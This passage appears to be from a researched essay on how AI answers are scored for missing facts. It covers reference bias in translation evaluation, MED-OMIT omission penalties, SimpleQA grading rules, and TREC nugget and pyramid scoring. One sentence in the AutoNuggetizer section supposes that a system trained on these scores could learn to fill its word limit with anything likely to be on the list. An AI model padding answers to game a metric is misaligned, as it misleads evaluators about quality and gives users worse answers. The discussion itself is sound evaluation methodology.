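Another reason to be cautious about the ranking is that Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the rubrics. Human annotators then revised them, but they may still favour the sort of content Gemini tends to include. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models in the same order when it was the judge, but it used the same rubrics, so this only shows that the two judges applied them in much the same way.

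A count of omissions is a poor measure on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 missed more checks than Claude Opus 4.6 (38.6% against 32.6%), but it contradicted half as many (2.6% against 5.2%) and got the higher score. Evaluators who counted only omissions would have preferred 4.6, even though it made more false statements.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measured precision and recall separately for six small or older models on three sets of questions. For each question, they gathered sources and had a language model extract a list of facts from them. They measured precision as fact-checking tools do, by the share of claims that the sources supported, and recall against the extracted list. The table averages their results over the six models.

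| Questions | Precision | Recall | Models with higher precision than recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11% | 7% | 6 of 6 |
| LongFact (38 topics) | 35% | 37% | 3 of 6 |
| LongForm (varied web sources) | 25% | 7% | 6 of 6 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. That fits the results for LongForm well, biographies less well and LongFact not at all. A true claim also lowers precision if the collected sources don't support it, so the low precision doesn't mean that most claims were false.

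The recall figures depend on a list of facts compiled under instructions to extract as many as possible and to include ones that offer "new insights or something unusual about the topic". A response could leave out most of these facts and still serve the asker well. Jafari and colleagues partly correct for this by having a language model rate each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the answer. The six models covered the top-rated facts more reliably than the full list, which suggests that much of what they left out was less important.

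But Jiang and colleagues describe a clinical test by Ismail and colleagues (2026) that suggests the opposite. It used 184 criteria written by clinicians for five deliberately difficult cases. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential to safety. More than half of these essential criteria were not met by any model. The omissions included advice to seek emergency care and warnings about unsuitable treatments. Five hard cases can't show how often such omissions happen in practice. Still, the two results may be compatible, because "important" means different things in them. A fact central to a topic appears in most writing about it, whereas a warning that matters to one patient depends on the details of that patient's case.

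### Weighing a missing fact by its consequences

A scorer can rely less on personal taste by asking what difference a missing fact would make. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, applied this to summaries of what patients tell their doctors. A language model lists the facts in a conversation and checks which ones the summary lacks. It also uses the full conversation to suggest up to ten possible diagnoses, then grades how much each fact matters to them. The penalty is 1 for leaving out a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

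How much an omitted fact matters depends on the case. Stephanie, a 49-year-old patient, complained of fatigue and dizziness, and GPT-4's summary of her conversation left out five facts. The penalty was 1 for her low haemoglobin, which is very likely relevant to the fatigue, and 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function. It was 0.1 each for leaving out that she had no shortness of breath, that she had been to Vermont and that she had eaten two cheeseburgers. The haemoglobin therefore accounted for more than half of the total penalty of 1.8. But as Schumacher and colleagues point out, the trip to Vermont could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease.

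A further rule protects clues to unlikely illnesses. For each diagnosis, the model groups facts that point to the same underlying process in the body, and a fact in a group of n facts gets a uniqueness score of 1/n. The penalty for leaving out a fact f is whichever of its scores is highest:

penalty(f) = max(importance of f, 1/n₁, 1/n₂, …)

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the groups that contain f. The summary's total is the sum of the penalties for all the facts it leaves out. If pain and swelling both point to inflammation, each has a uniqueness score of 0.5, because a doctor who reads about one can still suspect inflammation. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only sign of a Listeria infection, leaving it out costs 1, even when Listeria is unlikely.

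Three doctors checked 330 of these judgements. They agreed with MED-OMIT in 80% of cases on whether the summary lacked a fact, and in 89.3% on how important the fact was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the model's grade first and only had to change it if they disagreed. Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the importance of the same details barely agreed beyond chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement) until they had a written rubric.

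The weights matter more for judging individual summaries than for comparing models. Schumacher and colleagues tested eight models, and the ranking is the same by number of omissions as by total penalty. GPT-4 left out an average of 3.72 facts per summary and Llama 2 left out 9.82, but the average penalty per omission was about 0.65 for both and close to that for the other six. The better models left out fewer facts, but the facts they left out were no less important. The 0.65 average also suggests that the typical omission was not trivial, although the uniqueness rule pushes the figure up.

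MED-OMIT relies on a language model to judge what would affect a diagnosis. Schumacher and colleagues also explored a more direct test, which compares the diagnoses a model gives from the full conversation with those it gives from the summary. If they are the same, the missing facts made no difference, at least to that model's diagnoses.

Diagnosis is only one of the decisions that depend on a patient's record. A penicillin allergy has little bearing on whether a patient has pneumonia, so MED-OMIT could treat it as a minor detail, but a doctor who doesn't know about the allergy might prescribe penicillin. An evaluator has to know which decisions people will use a text to make before weighing its omissions by their consequences.

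## What does a reference answer do to the rating?

Few evaluators work out the consequences of every missing fact. Giving every rater the same reference answer and asking how well the response matches it is an easier way to settle what an answer should contain.

Suppose both raters of the chicken answer receive this reference: "165 °F in the thickest part. Let the meat rest for three minutes." Rater B no longer expects the answer to mention leftovers, rater A no longer expects it to mention colour, and they now agree on the mark. But both also take marks off for the missing resting time, which the official advice on chicken doesn't include. The reference has given the raters the same expectations, including one that comes from its author's mistake.

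The same thing happens with details that are true but optional. Whoever writes a reference includes some and leaves out others, usually without marking which parts are essential. Raters who use the reference can then agree closely with each other even though nobody has justified its contents. In the summary experiment by Liu and colleagues, scores based on a reference's facts were consistent but had almost no relation to people's ratings of coverage.

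### Same translation, different reference

Researchers can test this directly in machine translation by changing the reference while keeping the translation the same. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, used Chinese news sentences that four teams of professional translators had each put into English. Four groups of five English speakers rated the same machine translations of 100 sentences, but each group saw a different team's version as the reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five more raters, who knew Chinese, compared the machine translations with the original sentences.

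One of the machine translations was "But all this is beyond the control of you." The table shows the four references for that sentence and the scores each group gave. BLEU, in the last column, is an automatic measure of shared wording.

| Reference | Version of the sample sentence | Score for the sample sentence | Average score, all 100 sentences | BLEU, all 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
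| 2 | However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | But you can't choose that. | 2.8 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

The sample sentence scored highest against the reference it most resembles, but the raters weren't necessarily swayed by wording. "Not everything is up to you" is a weaker claim than "all this is beyond your control", so a rater who compared the meanings, as instructed, had good reason to give a low score against the faulty reference.

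The average scores over all 100 sentences also did not rise with the machine translations' similarity to the reference. The translations shared the least wording with reference 4, yet the group that saw reference 4 gave the highest scores. If the references caused the differences between groups, something other than shared wording was responsible.

Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters, and recommended comparing translations with the original text. Their main evidence was agreement between pairs of raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.197 for pairs with the same reference and 0.163 for pairs with different ones. But the gap is small, and it is probably even smaller for ordinary sentences, because they picked the 100 sentences whose machine translations varied most in similarity to the four references.

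Sharing a reference didn't produce much agreement either. The raters who worked from the Chinese reached an agreement of 0.190, almost the same as those who shared a reference. A reference probably increases agreement much more when raters have to check it fact by fact, as in the summary experiment, than when they give one overall score.

### Was it the reference or the raters?

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same ratings in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and found that the 2016 paper had understated the uncertainty in its agreement figures. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in an average by drawing many random samples from the data and seeing how much the average varies. The 2016 code drew only 50 samples, made each one smaller than the full data, and reported too narrow a range of the results. With these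 errors corrected, the uncertainty ranges for "same reference" and "different reference" overlap, so the difference in agreement could be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues also questioned the group averages in the table above. The highest and lowest differed by 0.76, but the averages of individual raters who shared a reference differed by up to 0.97. The groups might therefore have differed only because some had stricter raters.

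That argument is weaker than it looks because it compares single raters' averages with averages of five raters, which should vary much less. Given the ranges Ma and colleagues report, differences between people alone would typically put the highest and lowest groups about 0.3 apart. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap of 0.76 only once or twice in a hundred such experiments. This assumes raters were randomly assigned to the groups, which the 2016 paper doesn't mention. The group averages are some evidence that the choice of reference moves scores up or down, even though the agreement figures aren't.

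Ma and colleagues then ran a better test. Professional translators corrected each of the 100 machine translations, using the original text but not the reference. Crowd workers scored the uncorrected translations against an ordinary reference and, in a separate run, against the corrected versions. A corrected version differs from the machine translation only where the machine went wrong, so a good translation with unusual wording should score well against it. If raters mark down unusual wording, the same translation will score badly against the ordinary reference.

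That hardly ever happened. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885, and at 0.854 in a repeat with 70 translations from English into Spanish. Scores from BLEU, a program that counts shared phrases, correlated with the scores against the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. Differences in wording evidently affect people's scores much less than BLEU's.

Each set had one clear exception, caused by the reference's meaning rather than its wording. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the machine translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both translations are correct but differ in meaning, and raters marked the machine's version down.

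Ma and colleagues concluded that there was "no significant evidence of reference bias". But their test could not detect a reference that lowers every score by the same amount, because such a shift leaves a correlation unchanged, and they had also standardised each rater's scores, which removes it. So the two papers are compatible if changing the reference can raise or lower scores across the board but seldom changes which translations score well. Replacing the references could then distort a developer's comparison of this year's score with last year's, but there would be little risk in comparing two systems against the same reference.

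Later papers give conflicting accounts of what this experiment found. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, correctly lists it as evidence against reference bias. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, say it extends the 2016 finding and shows that low-quality references make raters more biased and less consistent. But Ma and colleagues concluded the opposite of the 2016 finding, and they didn't compare good references with bad ones.

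Toral also describes a case in which reference bias may have affected the ratings. At WMT, an annual translation competition, raters compared a machine's German-to-English translations and a human's with a reference translation by another human. The machine and the competing human got similar scores, which led to a claim that the machine had matched human translators. But the machine's wording was much closer to the reference, with a BLEU score of 35.9 compared with the human's 21.9.

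Toral had two professional translators compare the translations without using a reference as the standard. They preferred the competing human's version to the machine's by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%, with ties making up the rest. Toral suggests that reference bias contributed to the original result. But the raters had also changed. WMT had used crowd workers and researchers, and the one non-translator in the new test preferred the machine by 66% to 19%. A lack of expertise could therefore explain the original result without any reference bias.

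### References with errors in them

Kim and colleagues tested how scoring programs respond when a reference is wrong. They didn't test human raters, so their results don't show how people would react. They started with 705 passages translated from English into each of German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged the reference translations in seven ways. Five of the eight programs use the reference. The last column of the table shows how often the same machine translation scored higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one, as a range from the least to the most affected of those five programs.

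| Damage to the reference | Example or description | Passages whose score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "I ahve a book" | 0–2% |
| Untranslated fragments | "He bought ein Auto" | 0–1% |
| Wrong language | Spanish in place of English | 0–14% |
| Wrong sentence | a neighbouring sentence replaces the right one | 0–6% |
| Added content | a neighbouring sentence follows the right one | 0–3% |
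| Reversed meaning | "did not improve" for "improved" | 2–7% |
| Swapped names | "Pablo Picasso" for "Vicente Siso" | 23–98% |

Kim and colleagues count it as a failure when the damaged reference raises the score, and treat a fall as a sign that the program detected the damage. But a fall is also an error, because the translation being scored stayed the same. They define a robust score as one that reflects how the translation relates to the original text, not how far it agrees with the reference, so damaging the reference shouldn't change the score at all.

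Of the seven tests, the added-content test is the closest to marking an answer down for an omission. If the right reference is "He is tired", the damaged one might read "He is tired. He couldn't get up." The translation is complete, since getting up isn't in the original, but it now lacks half of the reference. All five programs gave lower scores on average. Scores fell by an average of 13 points out of 100 for chrF, which counts shared strings of characters, and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 for XCOMET, a trained language model.

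Swapped names instead raised chrF scores by an average of 43 points. The names alone are unlikely to explain this, because replacing a correct name with a wrong one should make the reference less like a good translation. The language model GPT-5.5 produced the swapped versions and may have changed other wording too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have left stylistic traces, but don't test whether these explain the rise.

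They also used the clean and damaged references to rank nine translation systems, which makes 36 pairs. Swapped names reversed the order of up to 8 pairs, and references in the wrong language reversed up to 4. The other five kinds of damage, including added content, reversed at most 2. So an extra sentence in the reference lowered scores considerably but hardly changed the ranking, presumably because every system's translation lacked that sentence.

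References also contain errors that nobody planted. Kim and colleagues looked at WMT competitions in which experts had marked the errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the four references used across three language pairs came 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th, in fields of 15 to 19. Depending on the competition, between 19% and 87% of reference passages contained at least one error.

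When a response is better than its reference, changing it to match the reference more closely can make it worse. For example, a system that translates a sentence correctly loses marks for not repeating a mistake in the reference. The problem also occurs outside translation. Fox and colleagues checked reference notes written by clinicians, and every note departed from the consultation it recorded.

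### Open questions have no original text

Two good translations usually differ in wording but not in content, because both have to convey the same original. But two good answers about chicken may share only the temperature, and if the reference mentions leftovers, a response that happens to mention them too will be rated higher.

The stable ranking of translation systems is therefore weak evidence that chatbot rankings would be stable too. None of the translation systems had any reason to add the reference's extra sentence, so all of them lost marks for leaving it out. Chatbots add different optional points, so an extra sentence in the reference can change which response wins. Pooling several references would bring in more of these extras.

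References can be too narrow even for short factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had an AI judge mark 624 answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with lists of reference answers. The judge accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the lists left out correct answers.

Facts from outside the list help AI judges score such answers. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that the original dataset had marked incorrect but that their own annotators judged factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI judges that had only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them between 0.645 and 0.780. The test included only correct answers that the dataset had rejected, so it favoured the use of retrieved facts and couldn't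 show whether they also led judges to accept wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues ran a larger test, using a grader they built called FactForm. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, and otherwise consults passages from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the answer can't influence which passages it finds. They compared FactForm with the reference-only judge on 384 new answers that annotators had checked.

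| Grader | Average marks withheld from correct answers | Average marks given to incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm was much less likely to reject a correct answer but more likely to accept a wrong one. Which grader is better depends on how much a developer minds each kind of mistake, and on the references. For answers that the dataset had marked correct, the reference-only judge made fewer errors overall.

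Removing the reference altogether also causes problems. Feng and colleagues cite work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which AI judges without a reference tended to overrate wrong answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) warns that a judge that writes its own reference may confidently get the answer wrong and then penalise correct responses.

### Do references stop AI judges from favouring their own answers?

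A reference might also help by giving an AI judge a standard other than its own preferences. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, had three language models answer 100 questions from each of three datasets, then had the same models judge all the answers against references. They found no significant tendency for models to favour their own answers, and attributed this to the references.

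They didn't run the judges without references, so they can't show that the references reduced self-preference. The models may have had little preference for their own answers on these questions even without them. The models were also old, such as GPT-3.5, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) still reports self-preference in every judge tested on medical answers.

Self-preference is also easy to miss if a developer looks only at the scores a model gives its own answers. In the medical study, a model called Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A harsh judge can still favour its own answers by scoring the others even lower.

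Badshah and Sajjad's results fit the pattern of AI judges being too strict when given a reference answer. For each of nine combinations of model and dataset, they compared the share of answers accepted by a majority of the AI judges with the share accepted by a majority of human raters. The AI judges accepted a smaller share in eight combinations and the same share in one, though most of the gaps were only one or two percentage points.

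One of the disputed answers gave Neil Armstrong's first words on the moon as "one small step for man", where the reference had "a man". Human raters accepted the answer, and the AI judges rejected it over the missing "a". Badshah and Sajjad think the judges were fairer than the people here, and the question did ask for his exact words. But people have argued for decades about whether Armstrong said the "a", so the judges rejected the answer because the reference took the other side of that dispute.

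### How SimpleQA limits what a reference can demand

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model compares each response with a reference answer and gives one of three grades:

- "Correct" means that the response contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
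- "Incorrect" means that the response contradicts the reference answer in any way.
- "Not attempted" means that the response doesn't give the whole reference answer but doesn't contradict it either.

One scoring method that Wei and colleagues suggest separates omissions from false statements. A correct answer earns 1 point, an unattempted one earns 0 and an incorrect one loses p points, where the developer chooses p. An omission therefore scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a false statement scores 1 + p points less.

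Taken literally, though, the definition of "correct" would penalise a response for lacking any detail in the reference. The grader's full instructions, reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), prevent this. Under these instructions, if the reference contains more information than the question asks for, "the predicted answer only needs to contain the information that is in the question". Their example is a question about which city OpenAI has its headquarters in. If the reference is "San Francisco, California", a response of "San Francisco" is enough. The same example appears in the grading prompt of *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026).

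Under this rule, the grader still takes the facts from the reference, but a response has to include only those needed to answer the question. In the chicken example, the grader would check the temperature against the reference and ignore the resting time.

The rule works for SimpleQA because Wei and colleagues made sure each question specifies the kind of answer it needs. They rejected "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", since both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, and required "which city" or "which company" instead. A question that needs a full date has to ask for the day, month and year.

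Even so, some correct answers failed. As a check, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Fifteen were the grader's own mistakes. Another 28 came from faults in the data, such as a question about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, when it had shown the car in two different years. Only 13 were the person's fault, seven of them because the answer was incomplete. So more than three-quarters of the rejections were undeserved, although these mistaken rejections affected only about 4% of all the answers.

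Developers can also lose the rule when they shorten the instructions. *Cortex* (2026) prints a brief SimpleQA prompt that requires the same information as the reference, lists "incomplete" among the reasons to mark an answer incorrect, and leaves out the warning about extra information. A strict grader could reject "San Francisco" for lacking "California". A partial answer that the original instructions would class as not attempted would be marked incorrect, just as a false answer would. Two papers could therefore report SimpleQA scores but treat omissions differently.

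Even with the full instructions, a broad request like "Tell me about George Washington" would leave a grader with almost nothing to require.

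## How can a scorer separate the facts an answer needs from those it could have had?

The George Washington problem arose in competitions for question-answering systems in 2003. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had been testing systems on short factual questions, where an assessor could mark a response right or wrong. That year it added definition questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?" and "What is mold?" A good answer to one of these contains several facts, but the question doesn't specify which.

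In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), Voorhees tested a scoring method on eight systems' responses to 25 definition questions. The method divides the list of expected content into facts that a good answer must contain and facts that are welcome but can be left out without penalty.

### Vital and okay nuggets

An assessor scores the responses to a question in three steps:

1. The assessor reads all the systems' responses, along with a definition by the question's author, and lists nuggets about the subject, each specific enough for a yes-or-no decision on whether a response contains it.
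2. The assessor labels a nugget "vital" if a definition can't be good without it. Later papers call the remaining nuggets "okay".
3. The assessor goes through each response and marks which nuggets it contains, in whatever wording. Repeating a nugget earns nothing extra.

For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one assessor listed three vital nuggets (his acting career, his accident and his treatment) and three okay ones (his activism on spinal cord injuries, his autobiography and his activism on human embryo research). Another assessor could easily have marked his activism as vital and his treatment as okay.

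Assessors can use the okay label for details they would have included themselves. In the chicken example, rater A could list "colour is no guide" as okay, and a response that left it out would lose no marks.

### How the score works

Recall counts only the vital nuggets:

recall = vital nuggets in the response / vital nuggets on the list

Precision is harder, because it requires a count of everything the response says. NIST's assessors tried to make such counts before the pilot and found the task unworkable. Voorhees asks how many facts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". But recall alone wouldn't do either, since a system could get full marks by returning every document it had. She therefore used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget in the response, vital or okay, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision is 1 if the response stays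 within its total allowance. If it is longer,

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

which is the same as the allowance divided by the length. A response twice as long as its allowance therefore has a precision of 0.5. The final score combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision. When β is 1, the score is the ordinary F1. Voorhees used 5 in the pilot and called the choice arbitrary. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports that the competition a year later used 3.

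One response about Reeve mentioned his acting, his accident and his campaigning, which gave it a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters. One of its five fragments was just "the name attraction", but useless text doesn't lower the score as long as the response stays within its allowance. This response was only about 170 characters long, so its precision was 1. With β = 5, it scores about 0.68.

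### One label can reverse a ranking

Suppose an assessor lists four vital nuggets and three okay ones for a question. Answer A gives three of the vital nuggets in 280 characters, and Answer B gives all seven in 1,400. With β = 3, the formula becomes 10PR / (9P + R).

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Allowance | 300 | 700 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.77 | 0.91 |
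| F if the nugget that A lacks is only okay | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Answer B wins although it is five times as long as answer A. The two scores would be equal if B grew to 2,800 characters, ten times the length of A.

Now suppose the assessor had labelled the missing nugget "okay" instead of "vital". Answer A would then have every vital nugget and score 1.00, while answer B would stay at 0.91. The answers themselves haven't changed, so their ranking depends on whether one person considered one fact essential or only worth including.

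The choice of β can also decide the winner. With β = 1, answer A beats answer B by 0.86 to 0.67 even under the original labels. In the pilot, a system whose responses averaged only 165 characters came fourth when β was 5, but first when Voorhees gave precision more weight.

### Were the scores stable in practice?

The pilot results were encouraging. Two assessors scored each question, each with their own list of nuggets. Average scores differed between the two sets of assessors (0.69 and 0.76 for the best system), but the rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. When the assessors gave overall marks for content and organisation instead, the rankings differed on four of the 28 pairs of systems. The lists weren't fully independent, though, because both assessors had read the same author's definition. The systems also varied so much in quality that most pairs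 would have been easy to rank.

Voorhees reports that in the full competition, with 50 questions, two systems' average scores had to differ by 0.1 before the organisers could be 95% confident that one was really better, and few systems were that far apart. Careless marking doesn't seem to be the main reason such a large gap was needed. In 2004, 13 pairs of submissions contained identical responses to the questions scored with nuggets, and the average scores within each pair differed by at most 0.012. Voorhees's remedy was to use more questions, which helps if the assessors' quirks vary from question to question.

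Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will pyramids built of nuggets topple over?*, traced some of the instability to the vital and okay labels. Of the 189 questions scored this way from 2003 to 2005, 51 had only one or two vital nuggets. If a question has one vital nugget, recall can only be 0 or 1. A response without any vital nuggets scores 0 even if it contains several okay ones, the same as a response with no nuggets at all. On many questions the median score was 0.

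Some of the labels are also hard to defend. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) reproduce a list, evidently for the Cassini space probe, whose first two entries are "32 kilograms plutonium powered" and "seven year journey". Both are labelled vital, though many people would accept a definition of the probe that didn't give the weight of its fuel. The 2004 rules made such choices likely because they defined a nugget as something the assessor found interesting, which may not be something the asker needs.

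### Asking several people what matters

Researchers who evaluate summaries had a similar problem, because two people who summarise the same text often choose different facts. In 2004 Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method, in which several people summarise the same material and each fact gets a weight equal to the number of their summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible with that number of facts. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown say they wanted a measure that could rate summaries with different content as equally good.

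The same method would work for the chicken question. Suppose four people write an answer. All four give the temperature, three say where to measure it, two say not to wash the chicken, two mention leftovers and one adds a resting time. A response with the temperature, the place to measure and the advice on leftovers has a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, the highest possible for three facts. A response that replaces leftovers with the advice on washing also gets 9 out of 9. A response that replaces leftovers with the mistaken resting time gets 8 out of 9.

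Lin and Demner-Fushman applied this idea to nuggets. Several assessors label the same list, and each nugget's weight depends on how many assessors call it vital. Recall is the total weight of the nuggets in the response divided by the total weight of all the nuggets on the list.

In the example of answers A and B, suppose that five assessors label the seven nuggets. All five call the three nuggets in answer A vital, and none calls the three okay nuggets vital. They disagree only about the seventh, which answer A lacks.

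| Assessors who call the missing nugget vital | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With several assessors, answer A's score moves by about 0.04 to 0.06 if one of them changes their mind, compared with 0.23 when there was only one assessor. But one vote can still decide a close contest, as it does here when the number falls from two to one.

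TREC first used nugget pyramids on a large scale in 2006. Dang and Lin, in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (2007), found that pooling assessors' labels made the scores more stable and better at telling systems apart. This took little extra work because the additional assessors only had to label an existing list of facts, not mark every response. But they couldn't vote for a fact that was missing from the list.

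### Popular facts aren't always necessary

Pooling assessors' judgments works best against personal quirks. If one assessor out of five is fascinated by plutonium, the mass of Cassini's fuel will count for little. Pooling doesn't remove expectations that most assessors share, even when those expectations are mistaken or only a matter of taste. If all four people in the chicken example had expected a resting time because other meats need one, it would have counted as much as the temperature. Pooling would also keep shared preferences, such as a liking for longer summaries.

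Votes can also undervalue facts that few people know. In the limescale example, the answer needs a warning about mixing acid and bleach. If only one assessor in five knows the danger, the warning gets a fifth of the weight of a fact that everyone thinks of. The others, like the asker, don't know to look for it. MED-OMIT, the scheme for weighing omissions from medical summaries, would give the full penalty for leaving out the iceberg lettuce if it were the only clue to a Listeria infection, but five assessors who hadn't thought of Listeria would probably all have labelled the lettuce okay.

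A pooled weight may also suit nobody. Suppose half the people who ask about prions are biology students who need the molecular details, and the other half have just seen the word in a newspaper. Giving those details half weight would be wrong for both groups. Dang and Lin discuss the wish to keep a model of real users in the evaluation. TREC had already asked its assessors to imagine an adult native speaker of English who is an average reader of US newspapers and has come across an unfamiliar term. With a description like this, assessors can argue about what that reader needs, which is more useful than arguing about what each of them finds interesting.

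### Can a language model write the list?

A NIST assessor needs about two and a half hours to write the nugget list for one question. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write the lists instead. They tested this approach in TREC's 2024 competition for retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. The questions, such as how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade, came from a search engine's logs and called for broad answers.

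The AutoNuggetizer program follows the old method closely. Another language-model tool first picks out the relevant passages. GPT-4o builds a list of up to 30 nuggets as it reads them, then labels each nugget vital or okay. The program keeps the 20 most important. Finally, GPT-4o marks whether each answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

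That score doesn't penalize length, though the competition capped answers at 400 words. Answer A would score 0.75 and answer B 1.00, and if the disputed nugget were relabelled "okay", both would score 1.00. Answer A can no longer win by being shorter, and training a system on such scores could teach it to fill its 400 words with anything that might be on the list.

NIST assessors also scored 45 submissions to test whether the automatic scores could replace human ones. For 36 questions they edited a list of facts drafted by GPT-4o, and for another 20 they wrote the list themselves. Pradeep and colleagues compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and chance would give 0.

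| Comparison with the fully automatic scores | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order (ignoring ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems' average scores, edited lists | 0.887 | 94% |
| Systems' average scores, human-written lists | 0.727 | 86% |
| Single questions, edited lists (average) | 0.490 | 75% |

The automatic scores are much better at ranking systems than at judging answers to a single question, evidently because many of the disagreements cancel out over dozens of questions. Pradeep and colleagues call the method inadequate for finding what is wrong with individual answers.

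The 0.887 agreement may overstate GPT-4o's performance, because the assessors had started from its drafts. Some of the drop to 0.727 comes from having fewer questions, since agreement was 0.826 with only 20 of the edited lists. The rest may arise because people list different facts when they haven't seen a model's suggestions.

Pradeep and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the answers against the lists people had edited, and agreement on single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what belonged on the list rather than whether an answer contained it.

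GPT-4o also listed more nuggets than people did and labelled a larger share of them vital. For the 20 questions with human-written lists, it averaged 18.7 nuggets and labelled 70% of them vital, while the human assessors averaged 13.7 and labelled 59% vital. That is about 13 vital nuggets per question, compared with the assessors' 8. On the slave-trade question, GPT-4o labelled it vital to say that African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves. On the list that people had edited, the sale of war captives was only "okay". The sample answer that Pradeep and colleagues print didn't mention wars, so it lost a mark on GPT-4o's list for omitting something close to what the assessor considered optional.

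The model's instructions to prefer nuggets that "provide more interesting information" may be partly responsible, because they repeat the weakness in the 2004 definition. GPT-4o also marked more harshly than people did. With the edited lists, it found full support for 27.2% of the nuggets, while people found it for 35.6%. GPT-4o judged many more nuggets partially supported, and these count as zero in the main score. A different model or prompt could give different results.

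### Does counting only vital facts help?

Wanner and colleagues' test set of doctored answers can be used to check whether the facts a model labels vital are the ones that matter. They built their nugget lists with AutoNuggetizer's method. A good measure of recall should fall sharply when the key information is deleted from an answer.

| Questions | Nuggets counted | Intact answer | Key information deleted | Relative fall |
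|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | all | 27.7% | 19.1% | 31% |
| One right answer | vital only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 48% |
| Open-ended | all | 24.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| Open-ended | vital only | 40.9% | 29.9% | 27% |

Counting only vital nuggets helps considerably when the question has one right answer, but makes little difference for open-ended questions, where GPT-4o labelled nearly ten nuggets vital on average. The falls in recall also overstate how well it detects a missing key fact, because the model that shortened the answers removed too much. It was supposed to remove one piece of information, but the shortened answers contained 24% fewer claims for questions with one right answer and 31% fewer for open-ended ones. Recall over all nuggets would have fallen somewhat even if the model had deleted only inessential details.

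Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that flags an answer if it is missing even one vital nugget. For open-ended questions, the rule flagged 91% of the answers with deletions, but it also flagged 87% of the intact ones. Even for questions with one right answer, it flagged 54% of the intact answers. Some of those may have been wrong, but GPT-4o had labelled about three nuggets vital for each of these questions, though each by definition asks for only one thing.

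A scorer could give each fact its own weight instead of dividing facts sharply into "vital" and "okay". Wanner and colleagues tried weights that decline steadily down a ranked list, but rejected the assumption that every fact matters more than the one below it. They admit that "it is not entirely clear where the weight values come from". They think the values depend on what users want, and perhaps on the type of question.

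### When any two will do

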